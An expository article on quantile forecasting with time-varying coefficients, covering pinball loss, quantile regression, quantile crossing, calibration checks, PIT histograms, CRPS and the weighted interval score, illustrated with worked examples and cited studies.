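# Quantile forecasting with time-varying coefficients

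## From a single forecast to a forecast distribution

Quantile forecasting estimates the value that an outcome should stay below with a given probability, called the quantile level and written τ. For example, if an electricity company forecasts daily demand at the 0.9 level, demand should exceed the forecast on only one day in ten. Forecasts at many levels together form a predictive distribution, which assigns probabilities to all possible outcomes.

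Forecasters usually calculate each quantile with a regression that gives a coefficient to every predictor, such as the weather or yesterday's demand. When the relation between the predictors and the outcome changes, coefficients fitted to old data no longer forecast well, so the forecaster needs coefficients that can change over time. Statisticians have developed methods with time-varying coefficients to forecast stock-market losses, wind power, inflation and epidemics, among other things.

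### What a mean forecast leaves out

A mean forecast gives the probability-weighted average of the possible outcomes. It leaves out how far the outcome may stray from that average, whether it can stray further up than down, and how likely any particular bad value is. Many decisions depend on this missing information. Electricity grids, for example, need reserve capacity because demand never matches the forecast exactly. *Adaptive Probabilistic Forecasting of Electricity (Net-)Load* (de Vilmarest, Browell and colleagues, 2023) notes that reserves in Great Britain have to suffice in all but 4 hours a year, which is a probability of 99.95%. The amount of reserve this requires can't be determined from expected demand alone, however accurate the forecast.

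A single number is also ambiguous, because a "best guess" can be a mean, a median or something else, and which of them scores best depends on the error measure. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) illustrates this with a simulation of 100,000 one-day-ahead forecasts of a volatile daily asset value. A "statistician" knew the process behind the data and always issued the true conditional mean, which averages about 1 in the long run. A "pessimist" issued 0.05 every day and an "optimist" issued 5. The statistician had the lowest average squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. On average absolute error, the pessimist did slightly better than the statistician, at 0.96 against 0.97.

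The statistician understood the process correctly, but the asset value is strongly skewed. Its median is only 0.455 times its mean, and the median minimizes expected absolute error. When Gneiting added a forecaster who had the same knowledge but issued the median, that forecaster's average absolute error was lower, at 0.86. The practical advice is to tell forecasters the score in advance, or to ask them for a named feature of their distribution and use a score that suits it.

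The mean minimizes expected squared error. The derivative of E(Y − q)² with respect to the forecast q is −2(E(Y) − q), which is zero only at q = E(Y).

### Pinball loss

The score that suits a quantile is the pinball loss,

ρ_τ(u) = u(τ − 1{u < 0}),

where u is the outcome minus the forecast and 1{u < 0} equals 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. An outcome above the forecast costs τ per unit of distance, and an outcome below it costs 1 − τ per unit. At τ = 0.5 the two rates are equal and the loss is half the absolute error. At τ = 0.9, forecasting one unit too low costs nine times as much as forecasting one unit too high, which pushes the best forecast upwards.

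How far upwards? Let F be the distribution function of the outcome Y, so that F(q) is the probability that Y is at most q, and assume for simplicity that F is continuous. The expected loss of the forecast q is

τ ∫_{y>q} (y − q) dF(y) + (1 − τ) ∫_{y<q} (q − y) dF(y).

Raise q slightly. Every outcome above q comes closer, which saves τ times the probability 1 − F(q). Every outcome below q moves further away, which costs 1 − τ times the probability F(q). The derivative is therefore

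−τ(1 − F(q)) + (1 − τ)F(q) = F(q) − τ.

The slope of the expected loss is negative when F(q) is less than τ and positive when it is greater, so the expected loss is lowest where F(q) = τ, which is the definition of the τ-quantile. Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, gives the same derivation and traces solutions of this kind back at least to Francis Edgeworth in 1888.

For example, the outcomes 1, 2, 4, 7 and 16 have mean 6 and median 4. Their 0.75-quantile is 7, the smallest value with at least three quarters of the outcomes at or below it.

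| Forecast | Total squared error | Total absolute error | Total pinball loss, τ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 166 | 20 | 12.50 |
| 6 | 146 | 22 | 11.00 |
| 7 | 151 | 23 | 10.25 |
| 8 | 166 | 26 | 10.50 |

Squared error is lowest at the mean (6), absolute error at the median (4) and pinball loss at the 0.75-quantile (7). If the 16 were 160, the mean would rise to 34.8, but the median and the 0.75-quantile would stay the same, because a quantile depends on how many outcomes lie on each side of it, not on how far away they are.

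The level τ also has an economic interpretation, which *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) bases on the possibly different costs of forecasting too low and too high. If each unit of shortfall costs a supplier three times as much as each unit of surplus, the supplier should order the 0.75-quantile of demand, since 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75.

### Linear quantile regression

So far the outcomes have been a plain list. Bassett and Koenker (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, extended the minimisation to the linear model. Let x be a vector of predictors, with a constant 1 among them, and write the conditional quantile, meaning the quantile of y given x, as

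Q_τ(y|x) = x′β(τ).

The estimate of β(τ) is the vector b that minimises the sum of ρ_τ(y_i − x_i′b) over the observations. Splitting each residual into a positive part and a negative part turns the loss into a weighted sum of those parts, so the minimisation is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Roger Boscovich fitted a version of median regression in the eighteenth century, but as far as Koenker is aware, nobody before the 1970s had thought other quantiles worth a regression.

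The fitted plane divides the data much as a sample quantile does. With n observations, p coefficients and no unusual ties, the number of observations strictly below the plane is between τn − p and τn. For 100 observations, two coefficients and τ = 0.9, that number is 88, 89 or 90.

The coefficient vector carries the label τ because a predictor may matter differently in different parts of the distribution. Suppose that

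y = x + x·e,

where x is positive and e is a standard normal error. Larger values of x raise the outcome on average and also spread it out. Since the 0.9-quantile of e is 1.28, the 0.9-quantile of y is x + 1.28x, a line with slope 2.28. The median has slope 1 and the 0.1-quantile has slope −0.28. So as x grows, the typical outcome rises, the good outcomes rise more than twice as fast and the bad ones get worse. A regression for the mean has slope 1 and nothing else to offer. One could of course add a model for the variance and assume normal errors, and here that would work, because the errors are normal. Quantile regression reaches the same lines without the assumption. Koenker and Hallock (2001), in *Quantile Regression*, accordingly describe the method as estimating an ensemble of models, one for each conditional quantile.

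### Why the coefficients have to move

Suppose now that the spread doubles, so that y = x + 2x·e, but the forecaster keeps using the old coefficients. The old 0.9-quantile, 2.28x, lies 1.28x above the centre, which was 1.28 standard deviations and is now only 0.64. A normal variable stays below that point with probability 0.74, so outcomes exceed the forecast about one time in four instead of one time in ten. The correct slope for the 0.9-quantile has risen from 2.28 to 3.56. By symmetry, 26% of outcomes fall below the old 0.1-quantile, so the interval between the two old quantiles holds 48% of outcomes instead of the intended 80%.

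The slope of the mean is still 1 throughout. A forecaster who looked only for bias in the mean forecast would find none.

If instead the spread stays the same but the slope of the centre rises from 1 to 1.5, the old 0.9-quantile covers about 78% of outcomes, which is hard to distinguish from the 74% in the earlier case. The lower tail distinguishes the two cases, because only about 4% of outcomes now fall below the old 0.1-quantile. Every slope should now rise by 0.5, whereas in the earlier case the upper slopes should rise, the lower ones fall and the median slope stay the same. The notation β_t(τ) therefore allows the coefficient to depend on both the date t and the quantile level τ.

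A forecaster who tracks the variance correctly can still miss a change in the distribution's shape. In *Time-Varying Quantiles*, De Rossi and Harvey (2007) simulated 500 observations from a mixture of two normal distributions, one narrow and one wide. Over the sample, the wide one became wider and draws from it became rarer, at rates that kept the overall variance at ten. These settings imply that the 5% quantile moves inwards, from about −5.6 to −2.5, while the 1% quantile moves outwards, from about −9.1 to −12.1. No single measure of spread can follow both movements, but the quantiles that De Rossi and Harvey fitted separately at each level tracked both quite well.

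Their real data look more like the doubled spread. They fitted slowly moving quantiles, without predictors, to 2,000 daily returns on General Motors shares from 1986 onwards, and used the data to set how freely each quantile should move. The setting was 0.09 for the 5% quantile and 0.08 for the 95% quantile, but only 0.01 for the median, so the tails of the returns moved while the centre hardly did.

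### How much of the past to use

The obvious response to change is to estimate the coefficients again on recent data only. Recent data are the most relevant, but there are few of them, and quantiles need many. For n independent observations, large-sample theory puts the standard error of a sample quantile at

√(τ(1 − τ)/n) / f,

where f is the density of the outcome at the quantile. The numerator shrinks towards the tails, but the density usually shrinks faster. For 100 draws from a standard normal distribution the standard error is about 0.13 at the median, 0.21 at the 5% quantile and 0.37 at the 1% quantile, though the last figure is rough, since on average only one draw in the hundred falls that low. To know the 5% quantile as precisely as 100 draws fix the median, a forecaster needs about 285 draws. For the 1% quantile it takes nearly 900, or more than three years of trading days.

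Older data reduce this error but can bias the forecast, because the coefficients may have changed since. In *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) found that, for ordinary regression after a sudden break in the coefficients, using data from before the break can still be optimal because the reduction in variance may outweigh the bias.

The same holds for quantiles, as a calculation shows. A forecaster wants to estimate the 0.9-quantile of a normal outcome with mean zero and has 25 observations from before a break in the standard deviation and 25 from after it. The errors below are root mean squared errors of the estimate, calculated using large-sample approximations.

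| Standard deviation before and after the break | Error with the 25 recent observations | Bias with all 50 | Error with all 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1.25 | 0.43 | −0.16 | 0.32 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.68 | −0.66 | 0.79 |

The forecaster does better to keep the old data after the small break and to discard them after the large one. In practice the forecaster doesn't know the size or date of the break, so no window length is right in general. Pesaran and Timmermann, in *Model Instability and Choice of Observation Window*, find that the length with the smallest mean squared forecast error varies over time.

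A window also drops observations abruptly, since each one counts fully one day and not at all the next. The forecaster can instead multiply each term of the pinball loss by a weight that declines with the observation's age. If the weights fall by 2% a day, the estimate is roughly as precise as one from 99 equally weighted observations. De Rossi and Harvey show that a model in which the quantile follows a random walk, moving each day by a small random step, leads to exponential weights of this kind. Larger steps make the weights decline faster, so choosing the step size involves the same trade-off as choosing the window length.

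This problem is worst in the tails, where change often matters most and data are scarcest. For the 1% quantile of the General Motors returns, the fitted setting was only 0.04, less than half the value at 5%, and the estimated quantile varied little. De Rossi and Harvey suspect that this may reflect the difficulty of estimating a 1% quantile at all. That seems right, so the nearly flat estimate is weak evidence that the extreme risk was constant.

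### Hindsight and real time

A chart of moving quantiles over past data can look convincing, but its interpretation depends on which data went into each point. Smoothed estimates use the whole sample, while filtered estimates use only the observations up to the date in question. The smoothed 5% quantile for October 1987, for example, draws on returns from November 1987 and later, so it is sensible as a description of the past but could not have been issued as a forecast.

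Smoothed quantiles fit past data well almost automatically. De Rossi and Harvey (2009), in *Quantiles, expectiles and splines*, prove that their time-varying quantiles have the appropriate number of observations above and below them, just as a fixed sample quantile does. About 5% of past returns will therefore lie below the smoothed 5% quantile even if the model has no value for forecasting. If the quantile can move without restraint, it passes through every observation.

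For the General Motors series, De Rossi and Harvey also forecast the 25% quantile one day ahead over the following 500 days. The filtered quantile was visibly more variable than the smoothed one, and about 27% of returns fell below it. With 500 independent days, the standard error of this proportion is about two percentage points, so the result is compatible with a correct forecast. However, the test covers only one quantile of one stock, and that quantile is not a demanding one to forecast because data are plentiful around it.

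De Vilmarest and colleagues distinguish offline from online forecasting models by the information they use. An offline model learns from a training period that ends at a fixed date, and afterwards only the predictors change. An online model forecasts the outcome at time t using all information up to time t − 1, so its coefficients can respond to the latest errors. Both give valid forecasts as long as their settings are also chosen without future data. If someone tries ten window lengths on the test period and reports the best, the choice of window has used future data. Leaving out one observation at a time, a common way to choose such settings, has the same problem when the later observations stay in. An out-of-sample test avoids it by evaluating the forecast on data later than any that went into it.

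### When quantiles cross

Because the forecaster fits each quantile level separately, the forecast for the 0.9-quantile can fall below the forecast for the 0.8-quantile. This is called quantile crossing, and it is logically inconsistent because an outcome cannot be more likely to fall below a lower value than below a higher one.

Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon (2007), in *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing*, separate two causes of crossing. One is estimation error, where the true lines are in order but the noisy estimates are not. The other is misspecification, where straight lines are wrong for some values of the predictors and more data would not help. In the example y = x + x·e, misspecification appears if the quantile lines are extended past x = 0, where they all meet. At x = −1, the extended lines put the median at −1 and the 0.9-quantile at −2.28. Lines with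 different slopes always meet somewhere, so what matters is whether they meet within the range of the data. Koenker concedes that they do in linear models that predict a series from its own past values. If the slopes differ across quantile levels, the order of the quantiles must reverse somewhere in the range of the series, and the model is at best a local approximation.

Time-varying coefficients probably make quantile crossing worse, because short memories increase the estimation error and the coefficients can drift separately at each quantile level.

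Chernozhukov and colleagues propose repairing quantile forecasts that cross by sorting them. For given values of the predictors, they compute the forecasts on a fine, evenly spaced grid of levels, then reassign them to the levels in ascending order. They prove that the sorted curve is never further from the true quantile curve than the original, on average over the levels, whether distance is measured by absolute errors, squared errors or any higher power. For example, if the forecasts for the 0.8 and 0.9 levels are 12 and 11 and the true quantiles are 10 and 13, both forecasts are off by 2. After sorting, they are 11 and 12, and both are off by 1. If the true quantiles were 5 and 6, the sorted forecasts would still be far too high, with the total absolute error unchanged at 12 and the total squared error reduced only from 74 to 72.

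Sorting therefore works well when quantiles cross because of noise, but poorly when they cross because the model is wrong. Chernozhukov and colleagues treat crossing that persists in large samples as a clear sign of misspecification, and recommend trying a more flexible set of predictors before sorting.

### From a grid of quantiles to a distribution

The same operation turns a set of quantiles into a distribution. The estimated probability that the outcome is at most y is the share of levels whose quantile forecast is at most y:

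F(y|x) = ∫₀¹ 1{Q_u(y|x) ≤ y} du,

where the Q_u inside the braces is the forecast at level u. Suppose a forecaster issues 99 quantiles of electricity demand, at the levels 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99, and 74 of them are at or below 40 gigawatts. Then the probability that demand stays within 40 gigawatts is between 74% and 75%. Between neighbouring levels the forecaster can interpolate, and a finer grid leaves less to interpolate.

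A few quantiles show much of a distribution's shape. The distance between the quartiles (the 0.25- and 0.75-quantiles) measures spread. If the upper and lower quantiles are not equally far from the median, the distribution is skewed. To measure how heavy the tails are, De Rossi and Harvey divide the distance between the 0.05- and 0.95-quantiles by the distance between the quartiles. This ratio is 2.44 for any normal distribution and 3.08 for a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is often used to model financial returns.

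The quality of such a distribution depends on its calibration and sharpness, and averaging the pinball loss over all levels leads to a single score for both, the CRPS. The grid provides no forecasts beyond its outermost levels. The British reserve requirement is at the 0.9995 level, far outside a grid that stops at 0.99, and a year of hourly data has only about four hours above the 0.9995 quantile. Forecasters who need such levels have to add a separate model for the extreme tails.

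## How calibration and sharpness are measured

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so checking it requires both forecasts and outcomes. Sharpness is the narrowness of the predictive distributions and depends on the forecasts alone. A calibrated forecast distribution can still be too spread out to be of much use. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) recommends making predictive distributions as sharp as possible, subject to calibration.

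Suppose each day's outcome is y = μ + e, where μ and e are independent standard normal variables and forecasters can observe μ beforehand. In weather forecasting, μ could represent the current state of the atmosphere. One forecaster observes μ and issues a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. Another ignores μ and issues a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2 every day, which is the distribution of outcomes across all days.

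The forecaster who knows μ and the one who ignores it are both calibrated, since in the long run 90% of outcomes fall inside each one's 90% intervals. Checking calibration alone would therefore not distinguish them, but their intervals differ in width. The intervals are 2 × 1.645 = 3.29 wide for the forecaster who knows μ and √2 times as wide, or 4.65, for the one who ignores it.

### Coverage and reliability diagrams

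The simplest check on a quantile forecast is its coverage, the share of days on which the outcome fell below the forecast. For a 0.9-quantile, the coverage should be close to 0.9.

The coverage of an interval is less informative than the coverage of its two ends. Møller, Nielsen and Madsen (2007), in *Combined Forecast and Quantile Regression*, forecast the lower and upper quartiles of the errors in power forecasts for Klim, a Danish wind farm. With one of their models, 49.1% of the test outcomes fell between the quartiles, close to the intended 50%. However, 29.2% fell below the lower quartile instead of 25%, and 78.3% below the upper quartile instead of 75%. Both quantiles were somewhat too high, so their errors nearly cancelled in the interval's coverage.

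A reliability diagram plots observed coverage against the quantile level τ at many levels, and a calibrated forecaster's points lie near the diagonal. In the earlier example where the spread doubled and the forecaster kept the old coefficients, 26% of outcomes fell below the forecast 0.1-quantile and 74% below the forecast 0.9-quantile. That forecaster's curve starts above the diagonal and ends below it, as it does whenever the forecast distributions are too narrow. If the forecasts are too high at every level, the whole curve lies above the diagonal.

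One diagram per series is unwieldy when there are many series. Shen, Browell and Castro-Camilo (2025), in *Adaptive Bayesian Very Short-Term Wind Power Forecasting Based on the Generalised Logit Transformation*, had forecasts for more than 100 British wind farms and proposed functional reliability diagrams, which use methods that treat a whole curve as a single observation.

### PIT histograms

The probability integral transform, or PIT, is the predictive distribution function evaluated at the outcome. If the forecaster gave a probability of 30% to values up to the one that occurred, the PIT is 0.3. When the distribution F is continuous and correct,

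P(F(Y) ≤ p) = P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(p)) = p,

so the PIT values are uniform between 0 and 1. A histogram of them, usually with 10 or 20 bins, should be flat apart from chance. A forecaster who issues only the deciles can draw it too, by counting how many outcomes fall between each pair of neighbouring deciles.

The shape of the histogram suggests what is wrong with the forecast distributions. Distributions that are too narrow produce a U shape, because too many outcomes land in their tails. In the example of the doubled spread, the first and last of the ten bins each hold 26% of the outcomes. Distributions that are too wide produce a hump in the middle, and biased distributions produce a slope.

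A flat PIT histogram does not prove that the forecasts are good. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery illustrate this with an example from the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, in which a head forecaster assigns each day's forecast at random to one of three students. One student sets the mean half a unit too high, another sets it half a unit too low, and the third has the right mean but a variance of 1.69 instead of 1. Every forecast is wrong, yet the distribution function of the PIT values differs from the uniform one by at most about 0.003, which is too little to see in a histogram.

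### Right on average, wrong on the day

In the extreme case, a forecaster asked for a 0.9-quantile gives plus infinity nine times in ten and minus infinity otherwise. The outcome always falls below plus infinity and never below minus infinity, so coverage is exactly 90% even though the forecasts contain no information about the outcome.

A quantile forecast can have the right coverage overall but not under particular conditions, which matters for time-varying coefficients. Suppose the outcome is normal with mean zero, and its standard deviation is 1 on calm days and 2 on volatile days, with equally many of each. A forecaster who always gives 1.9 as the 0.9-quantile has 90% coverage overall, but 97% on calm days and only 83% on volatile ones. Outcomes therefore exceed the forecast about six times as often on volatile days as on calm ones.

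Forecasts can even be sharper than the true distributions and still have a perfectly flat PIT histogram. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery give a general recipe, which can be applied to the calm and volatile days. On volatile days the forecaster issues an equal mixture of two normal distributions with standard deviations 2 and 1.5, and on calm days the same mixture with both standard deviations divided by 1.5. The average variance of these forecasts is 2.26, while that of the true distributions is 2.5. The forecasts are too narrow on volatile days and too wide on calm ones, and the errors in coverage cancel exactly at every quantile level. Sharpness is therefore a safe criterion only for forecasts that have passed a stricter check than average coverage.

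Conditional calibration is a stricter check than unconditional calibration, which coverage measures. A forecast is conditionally calibrated with respect to some information if it equals the τ-quantile of the outcome given that information. Gneiting, Wolffram and colleagues (2023) distinguish the two in their review, *Model Diagnostics and Forecast Evaluation for Quantiles*.

The least demanding choice is to condition on the forecast itself, which statisticians call auto-calibration. Outcomes should have stayed below 40 on 90% of the days when the forecast 0.9-quantile was 40, and likewise for every other forecast value. The forecaster with the infinities fails this test, since coverage is 100% after one forecast and zero after the other. The forecaster who always issues 1.9 passes, because there is only one forecast value to condition on. Detecting that forecaster's miscalibration requires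 conditioning on volatility. The dynamic quantile test, used for stock-market losses in the next section, checks for such patterns in the exceedances. Møller and colleagues instead estimate coverage as a smooth curve over a variable such as the date or the forecast horizon, and measure how far the curve deviates from the intended level.

Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, check auto-calibration graphically. For each value of the forecast quantile, they estimate the actual quantile of the corresponding outcomes and plot one against the other. This plot is also called a reliability diagram, but its axes are in units of the outcome, such as megawatts, rather than probabilities. They make the estimate with isotonic regression, which here finds the non-decreasing curve with the lowest pinball loss. A simpler alternative is a quantile regression of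 the outcome on the forecast. For a calibrated forecast, the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. Checking this is the quantile version of a test that Mincer and Zarnowitz devised for mean forecasts in 1969. A forecaster who runs the test separately at many levels and horizons will reject some good forecasts by chance. Fosten, Gutknecht and Pohle (2024), in *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality*, combine such regressions into a joint test over a set of horizons and levels.

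Quantiles suit this kind of checking better than measures of width do. The forecaster who knows μ issues an interquartile range of 1.35 every day, so the check pools the outcomes from all days. Those outcomes have an interquartile range of 1.91 because they include the variation in μ, and a perfect forecast therefore seems to fail. Gneiting and Resin prove that this can't happen with quantiles, because an auto-calibrated distribution always has calibrated quantiles.

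### Proper scores and the CRPS

Diagrams help diagnose a forecast, but a single number makes it easier to choose between forecasters. A scoring rule assigns a penalty based on the predictive distribution and the outcome. The rule is proper if a forecaster who believes the outcome follows a distribution F gets the lowest expected penalty by issuing F, and so has no reason to exaggerate or hedge. It is strictly proper if every other distribution has a higher expected penalty.

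The pinball loss does the same for a single quantile, and it penalizes the forecaster who issues infinite quantiles. In the example with y = μ + e, both that forecaster and the one who knows μ have 90% coverage at the 0.9 level. If we replace infinity with 1,000 to keep the loss finite, the first has an expected loss of 180 and the second 0.18.

For a whole distribution, the most common score in this field is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. It has two equivalent forms,

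CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx = 2 ∫₀¹ ρ_τ(y − q_τ) dτ,

where q_τ is the forecast τ-quantile. To see why they agree, take a quantile that lies below the outcome. Its pinball loss is τ(y − q_τ), or τ for each unit of distance between q_τ and y. Now fix a point x below y. The quantiles that contribute at this point are those at or below x, whose levels run from 0 to F(x), and their total contribution is 2∫₀^F(x) τ dτ = F(x)². At a point above y, the same argument gives (1 − F(x))². Adding up over all x gives the integral on the left.

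The CRPS has the same units as the outcome and equals the absolute error when a forecast puts all its probability on one value. The main alternative, the logarithmic score, is the negative logarithm of the forecast density at the outcome. It requires a density, which a set of quantiles does not provide, and a single outcome in a region of very low density can dominate the average score.

Another formula for the CRPS makes its connection with sharpness clearer:

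CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from F. If the outcome is also a draw from F, the expected score is ½E|X − X′|, which is a measure of how spread out F is. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ it equals σ/√π. The expected CRPS is therefore 0.56 for the forecaster who knows μ and 0.80 for the one who ignores it. Between forecasters whose distributions are correct given the information they use, the sharper one wins.

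Gneiting and colleagues simulated these forecasters on 10,000 days, with the following results.

| Forecaster | Coverage of the 90% interval | Average width | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows μ | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Ignores μ | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |
| Head forecaster with three students | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |

Coverage barely distinguishes the three, but the CRPS ranks them correctly.

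### The weighted interval score

Forecasters of epidemics often publish a median and several central intervals, and score them with the weighted interval score. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the interval score is

IS = (u − l) + (2/α)·max(l − y, 0) + (2/α)·max(y − u, 0).

The forecaster pays for the width of the interval and pays again, at a much higher rate, if the outcome falls outside. With median m and K intervals, the weighted interval score is

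WIS = (½|y − m| + Σ (α_k/2)·IS_k) / (K + ½).

Suppose a forecaster expects a median of 32 deaths in a week, with an 80% interval from 20 to 50, and 60 people die. The interval score is 30 for the width plus 10 × 10 for missing by 10 deaths, or 130. Multiplying this by α/2 = 0.1 gives 13. The median adds half its error of 28, or 14, so the weighted interval score is (13 + 14)/1.5 = 18.

The pinball losses at the levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are 4, 14 and 9, which also sum to 27. The interval score multiplied by α/2 always equals the sum of the pinball losses at the two ends of the interval, so the weighted interval score is twice the average pinball loss over all the quantiles. With many evenly spaced levels, the weighted interval score approaches the CRPS. Its advantage is that it separates the penalty for width from the penalty for outcomes outside the intervals.

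### Splitting a score into parts

A good score can come from good calibration or from good information, and two models can have a similar CRPS with quite different calibration, as with the Danish electricity prices in a later section. To find out which it is, one can compare three average scores: S for the original forecasts, S_C for the same forecasts after recalibration, and S_R for the best constant forecast. Then

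S = (S − S_C) − (S_R − S_C) + S_R.

The term S − S_C is the miscalibration, the amount by which recalibration would lower S. The term S_R − S_C is the discrimination, which measures how well the forecasts distinguish high outcomes from low ones after recalibration. The last term, S_R, is the uncertainty, which is the same for all forecasters. Meteorologists have split squared errors this way for decades. Bentzien and Friederichs applied the idea to the pinball loss in 2014, according to *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts using decompositions of the interval score* (2025), which uses it for intervals.

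The expected values below are for the 0.9-quantile of y = μ + e. The third forecaster knows μ but adds 1 to every forecast.

| Forecaster | Coverage | Pinball loss | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows μ | 90% | 0.175 | 0 | 0.073 | 0.248 |
| Ignores μ | 90% | 0.248 | 0 | 0 | 0.248 |
| Knows μ, adds 1 | 99% | 0.232 | 0.057 | 0.073 | 0.248 |

The forecaster who adds 1 is badly calibrated but still has a lower loss than the calibrated forecaster who ignores μ.

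The same thing happens with real data. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) compares forecasts of the 1% quantile of daily returns on S&P 500 futures from 2008 to the start of 2022. The HAR model predicts the variance from price movements within the day, while the GARCH model updates it from daily returns. Historical simulation takes the 1% quantile of the last 250 daily returns.

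| Model | Average score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | p-value of the calibration test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 4.018 | 0.270 | 1.831 | 0.003 |
| GARCH | 4.089 | 0.148 | 1.638 | 0.006 |
| Historical simulation | 5.114 | 0.077 | 0.543 | 0.321 |

The uncertainty is 5.579 for all three models. HAR has the best score but the worst calibration. Only historical simulation passes the calibration test, and its score is by far the worst. Dimitriadis and Puke conclude that regulators who judge banks' risk models by calibration alone may reject the most useful forecasts and accept ones that react slowly to a crisis.

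This only partly undermines the advice to put calibration first, because miscalibration is usually easier to repair than a lack of information. The forecaster who adds 1 only has to stop doing so, whereas the one who ignores μ needs new data. But the miscalibration term overstates how much recalibration would help in practice, since the recalibration is fitted to the same outcomes used to score it. And if the miscalibration changes over time, a correction that worked last year may not work now.

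The estimates also depend on the recalibration method. Gneiting and Resin use isotonic regression, which can follow any increasing relation but may overfit. Dimitriadis and Puke use a straight line, which is more stable and lets them calculate standard errors. Neither method can give a negative estimate of miscalibration or discrimination. Both regressions can leave the forecasts unchanged or replace them with a constant, so the fit with the lowest loss can't do worse than either option.

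### Sampling error and consistency bars

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's points will not lie exactly on the diagonal of a reliability diagram. With N independent outcomes, the standard error of the observed coverage of a τ-quantile forecast is √(τ(1 − τ)/N). For 400 days and a 0.9-quantile, this is 1.5 percentage points, so the observed coverage will lie between 87.5% and 92.5% about nine times in ten. *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams* (Bröcker and Smith, 2006) introduced a resampling method for drawing such ranges as consistency bars.

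But independence is often a bad assumption. If a forecaster issues a 42-hour-ahead wind forecast every hour and the wind picks up unexpectedly, dozens of successive forecasts will all be too low. The forecasts may still be calibrated, but 400 of them contain less information than 400 independent ones. Suppose the correlation between successive entries in the list of ones and zeros is 0.5, and halves with each further step. The variance of the coverage is then about three times as large, so the 400 observations are worth about 133 independent ones, and the range widens to between 85.7% and 94.3%.

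Pinson, McSharry and Madsen (2010), in *Reliability diagrams for non-parametric density forecasts of continuous variables*, found in simulations that an analyst who ignored correlation between probability integral transform (PIT) values would often reject perfectly calibrated forecasts. They simulated 1,000 series of 400 such forecasts with correlated PIT values, and drew 90% consistency bars as if the values were independent. The bars contained the observed coverage in only 54% to 67% of the series, depending on the quantile level, when the correlation simply died away, and in only 45% to 60% when it also had a cycle.

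One way to account for correlation over time is to simulate it. The method transforms the PIT values to a normal scale, estimates their correlation over time, and generates many artificial series that have this correlation but are calibrated by construction. The bar at each level shows the range of coverage across these artificial series. When the method used a sensible limit on how far back the correlation reaches, the bars contained the observed coverage in about 87% to 91% of the simulated series.

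Pinson and colleagues then applied the method to 42-hour-ahead forecasts of wind power in western Denmark, in three separate periods. Judging by eye, they would have accepted the forecasts in one period and doubted many of the quantiles in the other two. In one of the doubtful periods, the deviations fell outside the bars for levels between 0.1 and 0.55. In the other, they were within the range that correlated but calibrated forecasts could produce. The period with 800 forecasts had wider bars than the two with 600, because its correlation was stronger.

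Points inside the bars are consistent with a calibrated forecast but don't prove that it is calibrated. Each bar applies to a single level, so in a diagram with 18 levels one or two points may well fall outside their bars by chance.

### Testing whether one forecaster is better

Differences between scores have sampling error too. The standard test comes from a 1995 paper by the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano. It subtracts one forecaster's score from the other's on each date, divides the average difference by a standard error that allows for correlation over time, and compares the result with a standard normal distribution. Because both forecasters face the same outcomes, taking differences cancels much of the variation from easy and hard days.

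Suppose the average difference in CRPS over 400 days is 0.05 and the daily differences have a standard deviation of 0.4. If the days are independent, the standard error is 0.02 and the test statistic is 2.5, which is significant at the 5% level. If correlation between days triples the variance of the average, the statistic falls to 1.4 and is no longer significant.

In the comparison of S&P 500 forecasts, HAR is significantly better than historical simulation at the 1% level under this test, but there is no such difference between HAR and GARCH. So the data don't show which of those two has the better score.

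Dimitriadis and Puke extend the test to the parts of the score. As an example, they compare two surveys of expected US inflation, one of professional forecasters and one of consumers. The professionals have better average scores, but the difference is usually not significant. The two groups are similarly calibrated, but the professionals are significantly better at discrimination when it is tested separately. Testing one part leaves out the noise from the other, so it can detect a difference that testing the total score misses.

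### What a grid of quantiles misses in the tails

Forecasters approximate the CRPS by averaging the pinball loss over a finite grid of levels, and the result depends on the grid. For a correct standard normal forecast, twice the average loss over the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9 is 0.62, while the CRPS is 0.56, because the grid leaves out the outer levels, where the loss is small. Scores are therefore comparable only if they are computed on the same grid.

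If a score uses only the quantiles from 0.01 to 0.99, two forecasters who agree on those quantiles get identical scores, even if one thinks a catastrophe is impossible and the other gives it a probability of 0.5%. Extending the grid would hardly help, because the tails contribute so little to the CRPS that a model could be quite wrong about extreme risks and score almost as well as a correct one. For a correct normal forecast, the levels below 0.05 and above 0.95 contribute only 2% of the expected CRPS, and those below 0.01 and above 0.99 contribute only 0.1%.

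A tail-weighted score multiplies the pinball loss at each level by a weight before averaging. The weight (2τ − 1)², for instance, is zero at the median and rises towards 1 in both tails. It raises the contribution of levels below 0.05 and above 0.95 to the score from 2% to about 8%. The weight τ² puts the emphasis on the upper tail instead.

Scoring forecasters only on the days when something extreme happened rewards bad forecasts. Suppose the outcome is standard normal and only the days on which it exceeded 2 are scored. The true distribution has an average CRPS of about 1.8 on those days, while a forecaster who says 2.4 every day averages less than 0.3. Over all days, that forecaster averages 2.4 and the true distribution 0.56. Weights that depend on the level avoid this problem because they apply to every day, whatever the outcome.

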